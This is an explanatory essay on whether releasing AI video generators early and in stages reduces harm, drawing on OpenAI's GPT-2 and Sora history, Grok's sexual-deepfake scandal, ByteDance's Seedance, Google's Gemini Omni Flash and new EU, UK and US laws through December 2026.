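A company normally tests a filter by trying to produce the content the filter should block, but for child sexual abuse images this could be a crime. *Government launches effort to stop deep-fake child sexual abuse images at source*, in Today's Family Lawyer, reports that UK developers could not run such safety tests because they would be liable for creating or possessing the images. When OpenAI red-teamed Sora for child safety, it followed recommendations from Thorn and stayed within legal restrictions.

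Companies can lawfully test some parts of their safeguards separately. They can use ordinary photographs to check whether a classifier recognises children, as OpenAI did for Sora, and other material to check whether a filter catches adult nudity. Good results on both tests make it more likely that the service would block a sexual image of a child, but neither test checks this directly.

In November 2025, the UK government proposed letting "authorised testers" check whether AI models could produce child sexual abuse imagery. BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that testers could do this before a model's release, and that some campaigners thought the government should do more. According to the government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, ministers could authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet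 Watch Foundation as testers. The foundation's reports of AI-generated abuse material had risen from 199 in 2024 to 426 in 2025.

The proposal also covers other content that is risky to test for. *Crime and Policing Bill* (Hanson, 2025), a letter from the responsible Home Office minister, lists extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The latter are especially relevant to video generators after the Grok scandal.

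The bill has since become law as the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), but the Act did not immediately make testing lawful for everyone. Ministers first have to make regulations and authorise particular testers, so a developer without authorisation would still risk prosecution. Section 72, on AI tools for generating child abuse images, was also not yet in force in August 2026, when the official text still marked it as "prospective".

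A UK authorisation would not protect testers from prosecution elsewhere. US and British law differ on AI-generated abuse images, and in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*, Gullon-Scott (2026) says he believes one US ruling would fail in Britain. A company with red teamers in nine countries, as OpenAI had for Sora, would have to check the law in each.

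## What is the argument for releasing early and in stages?

Some kinds of misuse are too rare or too inventive to turn up in any test before launch, so a company that waited until it had found them all would never release a video generator. OpenAI's solution was iterative deployment, its policy of releasing systems step by step and improving the safeguards from what it observes. When OpenAI opened Sora 2 to a limited number of invited users and restricted their uploads, it described both limits as part of this policy. The argument for it has five premises:

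1. Developers can't foresee every misuse. In some cases, as OpenAI acknowledged in *Best practices for deploying language models*, no amount of prevention can rule out unintended harm.
2. Real use reveals misuse that research misses. OpenAI wrote in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that deployment had improved its understanding "far more than would have been possible through research alone".
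3. Misuse does less harm while models are weaker and have fewer users. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke in April 2025 of getting "feedback while the stakes are relatively low", according to The Singju Post's *Transcript of OpenAI’s Sam Altman on the future of AI*.
4. Fixes carry over to stronger models. In OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, the way to make the next system safe is "to learn from the current system".
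5. Society needs time to adapt. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* favours a gradual transition because it gives people and institutions time to understand the technology and regulate it.

If the four premises about misuse are true, a company can prevent more harm by releasing a weak model to a few people now than by waiting to release a strong one to everyone. Society's need to adapt is a separate reason to release this way, and it would apply even if the company learned nothing from its users.

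The argument resembles an older answer to a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what effects it will have. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is hard. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, van de Poel (2015) writes that most attempts to escape this dilemma have tried to predict the effects better. But prediction never removes all surprises, and it can draw attention to thrilling but unlikely scenarios, such as tiny self-copying robots consuming the planet. The alternative is to introduce the technology gradually, watch what happens and adjust. Van de Poel traces this approach to thinkers such as Karl Popper, who preferred small social reforms to revolutions because people could learn from the mistakes.

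### From GPT-2 to Sora

OpenAI first tried a staged release with GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It published the smallest of four versions in February 2019, larger ones in May and August, and the largest in November. OpenAI feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). The company used the nine months to study these risks with four research institutions and to watch online forums where misuse might begin.

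The team found people discussing misuse but almost nobody attempting it, and those who discussed it seemed to know little about machine learning. It attributed much of this interest to press coverage of GPT-2's announcement. The team said it couldn't rule out misuse by governments or sophisticated criminals, because they don't plan in public.

This result may mean that the delay gave people time to prepare, or that GPT-2 was too weak to be worth misusing. OpenAI leaned towards the second explanation in its 2025 account, which presents GPT-2 as an example of "outsized caution". Miles Brundage, a co-author of the 2019 report who later led OpenAI's policy research, objected that the company was rewriting its history. In Nolan (2025), *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, he argues that the GPT-2 release was fully consistent with iterative deployment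 because OpenAI released the model in increments and shared what it learned at each step.

OpenAI could observe misuse of GPT-3 directly because, from June 2020, it ran the model on its own computers and gave selected developers access through an API. It removed the waiting list in November 2021, citing progress with its safeguards (OpenAI, 2021). By March 2022 it had stopped hundreds of attempts at misuse. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political propaganda and malicious software, but it also encountered spam for dubious medical products and users who role-played racist fantasies.

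OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 supports the argument for releasing in stages. The company had limited the length of the model's output because past propagandists had written long articles. When it let a small number of customers generate longer texts, it found that the limit had made little difference to violations. It came to think that short posts promoting misleading content might be the greater danger.

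OpenAI used a similar approach for images. In July 2022 it began inviting a million people to use its image generator (OpenAI, *DALL·E now available in beta*, 2022). It dropped the waiting list later that year, when more than 1.5 million users were making over 2 million images a day (OpenAI, *DALL·E now available without waitlist*).

OpenAI put more emphasis on what the public would learn when it explained why it had released Sora 2. In a16z's *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, Altman said he wanted to "give society a taste of what's coming" because the world would soon have to deal with video models that could "deepfake anyone". In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, Bill Peebles, the head of Sora, said OpenAI wanted to avoid "dropping bombshells on the world". Altman also had reasons unrelated to safety. He thought Sora would help OpenAI's research and that people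 should have some fun.

### Three policies that are easy to confuse

"Releasing in stages" can mean that a company releases a model early, restricts it to a few people, or withholds some of its features.

| Policy | Example | What it can achieve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release early | Launching Sora 2 without waiting for a stronger model | Shows the public what the technology can do | Does not limit the number of victims |
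| Release to few people | GPT-3's private beta | Keeps the number of cases low while the company learns | The first users may be unlike later ones |
| Withhold features | Sora 2 without video uploads | Prevents misuse that depends on the feature | Teaches the company little about the missing feature |

A company can combine these policies. OpenAI released the first Sora to the public but let only a subset of users upload pictures of people, so it could study that feature on a small scale. A company can also adopt one policy without the others, for instance by releasing an early model to everyone with every feature available.

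Some of the reasons for releasing early and in stages support one policy and count against another. A private test with 300 artists does little to help society adapt, because hardly anyone hears about it. A popular public app is a poor choice if the purpose is to limit harm while the company learns. OpenAI could also inform the public without giving it access, as it did when it announced Sora in February 2024, ten months before the general release.

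Nolan notes that OpenAI's 2025 statement endorsed iterative deployment but did not mention staged deployment, in which a small group tries a model before a larger group does. The distinction matters when a company cites the benefits of caution to defend a launch that isn't cautious. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, worried that the statement offered "potential future justifications" for departing from earlier safety standards.

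### What a pilot can save

Suppose that 10 of every million requests lead to a particular kind of misuse, such as fake videos of a bank's staff asking for passwords. The company notices the pattern after 50 cases and needs another 14 days to fix it. The table uses these invented numbers to compare a pilot, a medium-sized release and a full launch.

| Requests per day | Cases per day | Days until the company notices | Days until the fix | Cases before the fix |
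|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 50 | 64 | 64 |
| 1 million | 10 | 5 | 19 | 190 |
| 10 million | 100 | 0.5 | 14.5 | 1,450 |

The pilot prevents 1,386 cases compared with the full launch, assuming the fix works and the company waits for it before admitting more users. But it takes more than four times as long. A company in a hurry might choose the medium-sized release, which prevents most of the same cases and takes less than three weeks.

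In all three releases, 50 cases occur before anyone notices the problem. The difference comes from the 14 days of repair, when the pilot adds 14 cases and the full launch adds 1,400. If the company could switch off the affected feature within an hour of noticing, the full launch would add only about 4 cases, and the pilot would have almost no advantage. A company that launches widely should therefore be able to disable each feature separately, even before it knows how to fix the problem.

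Slow reporting has the opposite effect. If victims take a week longer to discover the videos, the pilot has 7 more cases and the full launch has 700 more.

The pilot's advantage also depends on who takes part. Suppose the pilot users are invited professionals who commit this fraud a tenth as often as later users will. In 64 days the company sees about 6 cases, too few to notice a pattern, and opens the service to everyone. The fiftieth case occurs within half a day of the launch, and another 1,400 follow during the repair. The total is again about 1,450, so the pilot has delayed the launch by two months without reducing the fraud.

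A pilot doesn't help with very rare misuse either. If one request in 10 million is misuse, the small pilot would take almost 14 years to reach 50 cases. The full launch would reach 50 in 50 days and 64 by the time the company had a fix in place, as many as the pilot had in the original example. Misuse that rare builds up slowly enough for the company to deal with it after a full launch, unless even one case is intolerable.

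### Could laboratories learn the same things?

Critics can accept that real use is informative but still doubt that it is necessary. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, told Nolan that OpenAI's policy was an excuse to release products without first testing them properly in isolation.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 partly supports this objection. The company wrote that it hadn't anticipated some of the misuse, and that it had anticipated other kinds but underestimated how common they would be. More imaginative red teamers might have thought of medical spam, but they couldn't have measured how many people would send it.

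Tests inside a company can also reveal unexpected behaviour. The Sora team hadn't expected much from the feature that let people put themselves in videos, but when staff tried the app, these videos dominated the feed within days. OpenAI learned what would make the product popular without exposing the public to the app. However, employees had little reason to try fraud or harassment on a system their employer could monitor.

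Statistical forecasting may narrow the gap. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimated how likely each test query was to produce a harmful response. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably with the number of queries, and the paper used this trend to forecast failures in samples up to a thousand times larger than its tests. A similar method for video might let a company use 100,000 test requests to predict failures among 100 million. The company would still have to decide which harms to look for and use test requests that resembled real ones.

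The main advantage of observing real use is that it reveals misuse nobody has thought of and shows how common each kind is. Neither benefit applies well to sexual deepfakes, the best-known danger of video generators. OpenAI named them as a risk in its safety document for the first Sora, so it did not need to see victims before recognising the danger. A company can defend an early release on the grounds that it cannot foresee every misuse, but this does not excuse launching without protection against harms it did foresee.

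### Low stakes for whom?

OpenAI describes the stakes of current systems as low compared with those of future ones. *Planning for AGI and beyond* discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems generally smarter than humans, whose risks OpenAI treats as possibly existential. At TED, Altman named biological terrorism, cyberattacks and loss of control over self-improving models as big risks, and put disinformation in a separate group of concerns.

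By that standard, a fake sexual video of one student is a minor event, even though the student may have to change schools. In the worked example, the pilot reduced victims from 1,450 to 64, but each of the 64 was harmed as badly as if the company had launched to everyone.

A weaker model isn't necessarily much safer for these victims. To humiliate someone, a video has to show a recognisable face and be convincing enough, and a model that can make such a video can already do most of the damage. Better lighting or a longer clip adds little to the harm. The premise that weaker models do less harm is more plausible for fraud, where a clumsy voice or a distorted hand may warn the target.

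Defenders of early release can reply that waiting doesn't reduce the number of victims to zero. If a company skips the pilot and launches a stronger model a year later, it may face the same misuse with many more users. This is a good reply if the company can only choose between a small release now and a large one later. But it can also release the generator now and withhold uploads of real people until the filters work. It can then learn about other kinds of misuse without testing its safeguards on victims of sexual deepfakes.

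### Do fixes carry over?

Some safeguards clearly carry over from one model to another, such as the image classifier that OpenAI reused from DALL·E in Sora. A database of known abuse images is just as useful whichever model generates the video.

Lessons from one model are less likely to apply to the next when the new model can do something new. The first Sora made silent clips, so OpenAI could learn little from it about imitated voices, which became a concern when Sora 2 added synchronised sound. Trager told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases new versions often and changes little each time, but he was not convinced that OpenAI's successive systems would be similar enough. OpenAI also cautions that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

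The argument for releasing in stages is also a reason to add one new ability at a time. If a company introduces sound, face uploads and a social feed together, it may struggle to tell which one caused a rise in harassment, and its pilot will have tested a combination of features that the next version may not have.

### Adaptation and competition

Solaiman and colleagues hoped that releasing GPT-2 slowly would give the public time to learn to trust written text a little less. People may need to make the same adjustment for video. Journalists can learn to verify clips, banks can stop accepting a face on a call as proof of identity, and legislators can close gaps in the law. Most of this takes months or years, and it only helps if it happens before the next model is released.

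Like labels on AI-generated videos, adaptation makes viewers harder to deceive but does little for the victims of sexual deepfakes.

An early release may also shorten the time available, because competitors respond to it. *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists "accelerating an unsafe race" among the reasons OpenAI might one day change its approach. A company can reply that its rivals will release similar models anyway, as Altman implied when he said that such video would soon be everywhere. That may be true, but if every company in a race acts on this reasoning, they all release sooner than they would otherwise have chosen to.

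Caution can also spread from one developer to others. While OpenAI was holding back the larger versions of GPT-2, the developers of another text generator, GROVER, adopted a similar staged release, and the company Hugging Face kept some of its models private. A student in Munich who had planned to publish a copy of GPT-2 changed his mind after talking to researchers. But most of these developers were researchers or small companies, while video services now compete for paying customers.

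Brundage's main concern was that OpenAI's 2025 statement would require people to produce "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before the company slowed down. Staging can't provide much protection under such a rule, because a small pilot rarely produces overwhelming evidence. It is safer to make the company justify each expansion with evidence. In the worked example, the company could decide beforehand to stay at 100,000 requests a day until new tests confirmed that the fix worked, even if no more victims complained.

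### The public as experimental subjects

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". Van de Poel argues that introducing any technology people have little experience with amounts to an experiment, whether or not anybody intends it, and asks what would make such an experiment acceptable.

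In medicine, the usual approach starts with informed consent. Van de Poel doubts that this can work for new technologies. It may be impossible to identify everyone a technology could affect, and requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto. Developers also can't inform people about risks they don't yet know.

These difficulties apply to political deception, where a fake video can affect millions of viewers, but they are much less serious for videos of real people. The person is identifiable, and a service can refuse to use a face until its owner agrees, as Sora 2 did with recorded characters, so a company that allows uploads of any face can't excuse itself by saying that consent was impractical.

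Van de Poel proposes 16 conditions for responsible experiments, based on the ethics of medical research. He intends them as a framework for debate, and strong moral reasons can override any of them. The table applies seven of them to a small pilot of a video generator.

| Condition | Does a small pilot meet it? |
|---|---|
| The developer has first used other reasonable ways to learn about the risks | Only if thorough testing came first |
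| The experiment grows in deliberate steps | Yes |
| The developer can and will adapt or stop it | It can stop the service, but not the spread of videos already made |
| The subjects are informed | Users can be, but people shown in videos may never hear of the pilot |
| A democratically legitimate body has approved it | Not unless the law requires this |
| The subjects can withdraw | Users can leave, but victims can't |
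| Harm is reversible, or victims receive compensation | Usually not reversible, and a pilot doesn't provide compensation |

A pilot does well on the conditions about scale but badly on those about people who never signed up. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, an article on biofuels that builds on van de Poel's work, points out that calling something an experiment implies someone can cancel it. OpenAI couldn't remove a sexual deepfake that users had already copied to other sites, even though it could withdraw the feature overnight.

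The best reply is that nobody can reverse the harm from a later launch either, and a pilot at least keeps the harm small. Even so, staging leaves some of the obligations in the conditions unmet. A company could also offer victims a fast way to remove videos, pay them compensation, and let an outside body decide when the pilot may grow, none of which would slow its learning much.

### What open-weight models change

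The argument so far depends on the company running the model on its own computers. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers a neural network learns during training, so that anyone can download and run the model. The developer then can't see the prompts, suspend an abusive user or switch off a feature. People can also retrain the model on the kinds of material its developer filtered out.

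Staging loses most of its value under these conditions. A release stays limited to a few people only until one of them shares the file. If the developer finds a problem and publishes a safer version, people who want to misuse the model can keep using the old one. In the worked example, cases would continue after the fix for as long as anyone used the old version.

OpenAI published GPT-2's weights, so it had to look for misuse on public forums instead of in its own logs. Because it could not undo a release, it had to decide whether to release each larger model based on what it knew about the smaller ones. It did give research partners early access to the larger versions, either under a legal agreement or through a secure interface. The developer of an open video model could do something similar by running it as a monitored service for several months before publishing the weights. OpenAI said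 in its 2025 statement that a developer should first consider how a malicious user might modify the model.

Open models also limit what closed services can achieve. If a company doesn't let users upload faces but an open model can animate any photograph, a determined abuser will use the open model. Similarly, after two groups of students replicated GPT-2, Solaiman and colleagues decided that secrecy could no longer keep the technology from motivated people.

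Withholding a feature still protects people from less determined abusers. Running an open video model usually takes suitable hardware and some technical skill, whereas an app takes a minute to install. Solaiman and colleagues compared easy-to-use tools to an app for making deepfakes, and expected such tools to make misuse possible for people without technical skill. Suppose that withholding face uploads from a popular service would prevent 1,000 abusive videos if abusers had no alternative, but that they make 300 of those videos with an open model instead. The restriction would still prevent 700, probably including many by teenagers targeting classmates, but few by organised fraudsters. It will prevent fewer as open models become better and easier to use, so a company that withholds a feature has a limited time to build safeguards for it.

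## What did staged releases of video generators show?

OpenAI released Sora in stages over two years, so its history is a long test of whether gradual release makes video generators safer. xAI, ByteDance and Google made different choices. Any case where early use revealed a problem that testing had missed, and the company fixed it before many people suffered, is evidence for gradual release.

### Sora, from preview to app

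| Stage | Who had access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024, preview | Red teamers and invited artists | No public access |
| December 2024, first Sora | Adults | Only a subset of users could upload pictures of people |
| September 2025, Sora 2 | Invited users aged 13 and over | No video uploads, few photographs of people |
| Late 2025 to April 2026, wider access | Users without an invitation | By March, photographs of people only with a statement of consent |

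The preview fits the argument well because, for ten months, testers found ways past the safeguards, and OpenAI strengthened those safeguards before releasing Sora to the public. But red teamers found most of the flaws that OpenAI described, so the preview is better evidence for careful testing than for early public use.

The first Sora, launched in December 2024, caused much less public controversy than Sora 2. OpenAI's limit on uploads may have helped, but the first Sora also made silent clips and had no popular app to spread them, so it would probably have caused less trouble even without the limit.

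Sora 2 required an invitation, but its release was still large. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* reports that the app topped Apple's download chart and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT. Some people who downloaded it presumably had no invitation yet. Limiting who could use the app didn't limit who could see its videos, because anyone with access could post them on TikTok or X, and it didn't protect the people shown in them.

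The main public problems emerged within three weeks. The table counts days from the launch on 30 September 2025.

| Problem | OpenAI's response | Days after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Copyrighted characters, from the first days | On 3 October, Altman promised rights holders more control, closer to opting in | 3 |
| A man resembling Zelensky, generated by NewsGuard on 10 October | The same prompt failed by 15 October | 15 at most |
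| Disrespectful videos of Martin Luther King Jr., from the first days | On 16 October, OpenAI paused videos of King at his estate's request | 16 |
| Videos of the actor Bryan Cranston, who had not agreed | On 20 October, OpenAI promised stronger safeguards in a joint statement with Cranston and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA | 20 |
| Online tools that removed the visible watermark, within about a week | OpenAI still had C2PA metadata and its internal search tools | No equivalent fix |

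These delays are short for a policy change, but a video can go viral in less time. The changes also depended on complaints. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026), OpenAI cracked down on videos of King, Michael Jackson and the children's presenter Mister Rogers only after an outcry from family estates and an actors' union.

Only the Cranston and Zelensky cases clearly support the claim that real use reveals problems that testing misses. Sora's rules required Cranston's consent and prohibited videos of living public figures such as Zelensky, so the videos of both men showed that the safeguards had failed.

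The King videos were possible because OpenAI had chosen to allow historical figures. OpenAI learned from the launch that families objected to this choice, but it could have learned that by asking a few estates. It had even less reason to be surprised about copyright, because it had told studios before the launch that they would have to opt out if they didn't want their characters to appear.

King's family, Cranston and the studios suffered the harm while OpenAI revised its rules, but they could at least attract attention. A private person whose face appeared in a humiliating video had no union or estate to negotiate a joint statement, and would probably have waited longer for a change.

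### What OpenAI changed in its safety statement

OpenAI published a list of Sora's protections, *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), on launch day and a revised version on 23 March 2026. Much of the wording is identical, so the differences are easy to find.

| Subject | September 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Visible watermark | On all videos "at launch" | On "many outputs", with the creator's name; always on shared videos made from photographs of people |
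| Metadata and search tools | C2PA on every video, plus internal image and audio search | Unchanged |
| Photographs of real people | Not mentioned | Allowed if the user attests to consent, with stricter filters than for characters |
| Photographs of children | Not mentioned | Stricter still |
| Recorded characters | Owners control access, see drafts and can set preferences, such as always wearing a fedora | Same controls, plus optional limits on embarrassing scenes and major changes in appearance |
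| Public figures | Blocked unless they use the characters feature | Unchanged |
| Feed | Suitable for teenagers | Suitable for all users, with extra filtering for teenage accounts |
| Teenagers' messages and scrolling | Parental controls and default limits | Unchanged |
| Filters on prompts, frames and speech | Checks before and after generation | Unchanged |
| Music | Blocks imitations of living artists and existing works | Unchanged |
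| Reporting | Videos, profiles and comments | Also direct messages and characters |
| Blocking another user | Hides the profile and prevents messages | Also hides posts and prevents use of the character |

Some of the revisions seem to respond to how people used the product. For example, a user who blocks a harasser would also want to stop that person from using their character, but the September list doesn't mention a way to do this. The new option to avoid embarrassing scenes suggests that some people had let others use their likeness and then disliked the results.

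OpenAI relaxed its rules on watermarks and photographs. This can fit a staged release, in which a company starts with strict rules and loosens them as evidence comes in, but OpenAI gave no figures on misuse or deception to justify either change. The visible watermark was already somewhat less useful because people could remove it with online tools. Still, most people who share a video don't bother to remove the mark, so leaving it off some videos probably made viewers more likely to be misled by people who weren't trying to deceive them.

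The March post also leaves out the biggest changes after the launch, which were the pause on videos of King and the new controls for owners of copyrighted characters. The two posts cover the reporting buttons but not the disputes that forced OpenAI to change its policies.

### Why the closure settles little

On 24 March 2026, the day after it published the revised post, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. Axios reported that the company wanted to narrow its focus and, like its competitors, was short of computing power. OpenAI planned to move Sora's researchers to simulating the physical world for robotics.

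Public interest had also faded. Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) cites an estimate that new downloads fell by 32% from November to December 2025, a time of year when most apps do well. By January, according to Axios, downloads had fallen by 45%. *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026) reports that Sora earned too little to justify the large amount of computing power it used, and that industry sources thought it had fallen behind its competitors. The closure also ended an agreement for Disney to license more than 200 characters to OpenAI and invest $1 billion in the company, though no money had been exchanged.

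These reasons are enough to explain the closure, so it isn't evidence that Sora's safeguards had failed or that they had worked. A product can lose money whether or not it is safe. To test the argument for staged release, outsiders would need to know how often Sora produced forbidden videos at each stage and whether that rate fell as OpenAI made changes, but OpenAI never published such figures.

The closure also meant that OpenAI could not test whether what it learned from Sora 2 would apply to a stronger video model. Some of what it learned about safeguards may still be useful, since its image generators use a similar reasoning monitor. But most of the benefits that OpenAI had promised from early release had not yet arrived, and the people shown in unwanted videos had already been harmed.

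Sam Gregory, director of Witness, a non-profit that works against deceptive AI, told Field that companies seemed to change course for business reasons rather than because of real harm. He argued that within six months Sora had made it normal for people to doubt what they saw, whether comedy or war footage, and that the consequences would "reverberate even if the app is gone".

Other video generators were available at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of this doubt Sora caused. But Gregory's complaint raises a problem for OpenAI's argument about helping society adapt. Altman wanted people to learn that they could no longer trust video, and Gregory considers that loss of trust a harm. People who become suspicious of fake clips may also reject real ones.

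### Grok: a wide release followed by limits

xAI did roughly the opposite of a staged release. It gave a large public the ability to alter photographs of real people and restricted it only after widespread abuse. Most of the evidence from the first weeks concerns still images made by Grok's account on X, but Grok Imagine also made videos, and the same company was responsible for both.

*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that in late December 2025, users began flooding Grok's account with requests to undress women and children in real photographs. Truthdig's *Legal Loopholes and Embrace of AI* cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including 23,000 of children. The estimate works out to an average of more than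 11,000 images an hour, including one of a child about every 41 seconds.

Conger and colleagues gave a lower figure of at least 1.8 million. The two estimates don't conflict, because theirs covers only women and, according to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*, nine days.

The first restrictions came slowly and left large gaps:

- By 6 January, the images had caused an international backlash, which Chan (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*, described.
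- On 9 January, X limited image editing to paying users. Futurism noted that those users could still undress people, and that Grok's website continued to produce graphic images free of charge.
- On 11 January, Malaysia and Indonesia imposed blocks.
- Later that month, X announced the restrictions on revealing clothing described earlier.

NEN's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* reports that the UK's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, called it an insult that people could still make such images if they paid. Reuters later found that Grok still sexualised people even when users said those people had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

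Five months after the first restrictions, WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026) reported that dozens of public Grok Imagine links still led to sexualised content, out of hundreds that journalists reviewed. Some of the images and videos showed real people without their consent, including celebrities and the US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

These links can't establish how common the abuse was, since Grok Imagine apparently didn't publish users' creations by default. But xAI's monitoring failed, because the material was on Grok's own website, where xAI could have found it as easily as the journalists did, and it became unavailable only after WIRED contacted the companies. Within a week, xAI released Grok Imagine Video 1.5.

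Testing should have caught nearly all of what early use revealed here. Sexual deepfakes were a well-known danger, and a tester could have asked Grok to undress someone in a photograph on the first morning. A small trial would also have exposed the problem. If X had offered the feature to 1% of its users and they had behaved in the same way, Grok would have made an average of more than 100 sexualised images an hour. Staff could have stopped the trial that day, when only a small fraction of the eventual harm had been done.

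Observing abuse also helps only if a company has people to act on it. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites reports that Grok's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025, when the service had tens of millions of monthly users. Vergnolle concludes that its safeguards were "removed, or never built" for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. The women and children in the images were harmed as a result.

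### Seedance: a regional launch and a later fix

According to TechSpot, ByteDance released Seedance 2.0 on 12 February 2026, first to users of its Chinese editing app Jianying, with access through CapCut to follow elsewhere. Staging the release by region limited who could make videos, but users in China could still make videos of Americans and post them worldwide.

The clips spread on Western social media almost immediately, Information Age reported. The best-known one showed Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting on a rooftop. The film-maker who posted it said his prompt was only two lines long, according to Screen Daily.

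ByteDance took much longer to add safeguards to Seedance 2.0 than OpenAI took to make its first changes to Sora 2. Within about a week of the launch, ByteDance promised to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised use of intellectual property and likenesses, according to Screen Daily. The studios' Motion Picture Association sent it a cease-and-desist letter on 20 February. By the end of March, ByteDance had added watermarks and copyright safeguards and was beginning a global rollout, which The Next Web's *ByteDance adds watermarking and IP guardrails to Seedance 2.0* (2026) called cautious.

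Seedance 2.5 followed on 31 July, five and a half months after version 2.0. PlayGround.ru's *Seedance 2.5 начал блокировать создание дипфейков Круза и Питта* reports on a study in which the new version blocked uses of Hollywood material that version 2.0 had allowed, including deepfakes of Cruise and Pitt.

On 17 August, ByteDance and the Motion Picture Association announced an agreement to keep working together on safeguards. *Hollywood strikes copyright deal with ByteDance over AI tools* (Sunil, 2026) reports that they credited Seedance 2.5 with advances in protecting intellectual property. TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026) reports that the association also confirmed ByteDance had acted on its feedback. This is fairly good evidence of improvement, because six months earlier the association had accused the company of "pervasive and widespread infringement".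 But after signing the agreement, both sides had a reason to present it as a success, so the study is valuable as separate support.

ByteDance could have anticipated the problem it fixed without releasing Seedance 2.0 early, because studios had made similar complaints about OpenAI's Sora 2 only four months before. The imitation of Pan Tianhong's voice, which led ByteDance to withdraw a feature, is a better example of what early use can reveal, because few testers would have thought to check for it.

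Studios and actors suffered most of the visible harm, and they got a remedy partly because they could threaten legal action. Their problem is also easier to solve than most, because a company can list famous characters and actors, and the studios can tell it what to add. No such list covers private people, so blocking Tom Cruise is weak evidence that Seedance protects a schoolteacher. Private people depend more on its restrictions on uploading real faces.

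ByteDance has since used a smaller first stage. In October, it offered a 4K version of Seedance 2.5 to 20 studios and directors, according to EconoTimes' *ByteDance Gives 20 Global Studios and Directors Access to Seedance 2.5 4K* (2026). About 20 productions were testing it. As with the artists who tried the first Sora, these users' testing is unlikely to reveal much about fraud or harassment.

### Gemini Omni Flash: one ability held back

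Google released Gemini Omni Flash to the public in May 2026 but restricted the speech editing described earlier. Google DeepMind said the restriction applied "for now".

The company recognised the risk without first seeing a wave of false confessions or invented political statements, so its decision is evidence that testing and foresight can identify some dangers before the public does. The main drawback was for people with legitimate uses, such as a teacher who wanted to correct a mistake in a recorded lesson.

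In a staged release, a company is also supposed to learn and then widen access, and there is less evidence that Google has done this. The model card doesn't give a date for lifting the restriction or state what evidence would justify it. Google has updated the model twice since May, but it is unclear whether either update relaxed the limit on speech. If Google opens the feature without starting with a small group, it will have little experience of real misuse to guide it.

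The restriction also does not prove that the rest of Omni's safeguards work. People can still try to deceive others with a newly generated speaker, or use another company's tool to alter someone's words. The evidence supports only the conclusion that Google avoided exposing the public to a risk it had already identified.

### Which laws now apply

When OpenAI launched Sora 2, it largely decided for itself how much misuse to tolerate while it learned. Several laws now limit that choice, though most apply to only some companies or harms. The table gives their status in early December 2026.

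| Law | Main duty | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, new bans | Don't offer systems that make sexual content of real people without consent, or child abuse material, without adequate safeguards | Applies since 2 December |
| EU AI Act, transparency | Label deepfakes and add machine-readable marks | Applies since 2 August; systems already on the market had until 2 December to add marks |
| EU Digital Services Act | Very large platforms must assess and reduce risks | Investigation of X over Grok still open |
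| UK Online Safety Act | Platforms must assess and reduce the risk of illegal content | Investigation of X over Grok still open |
| US Take It Down Act | Platforms must remove intimate images, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown | Removal duty applies since 19 May |

The new EU bans bear most directly on the argument for early release. Radel-Cormann (2026), in *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*, explains that they cover systems built to make sexual deepfakes and general systems for which such content is a foreseeable and reproducible result. A provider's safeguards must account for "reasonably foreseeable misuse" and correct misuse that people observe or report. A company can therefore no longer lawfully launch in the EU without protection against sexual deepfakes and plan to add it after the first complaints. It is also now legally required to learn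 from misuse, at least for this kind of content.

The law doesn't specify how effective a filter has to be. In OpenAI's test, Sora 2's filter caught 98.4% of sexual content involving a real person's likeness, and a regulator could reasonably argue that this does or doesn't prevent abuse "reliably". Much may depend on how quickly a company deals with the content its filter misses.

National authorities enforce the bans (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026). *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular websites for undressing people in photographs were still accessible in the EU the day after the bans took effect. One day is too short to judge enforcement, but companies that ignore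 the law will not shut down on their own.

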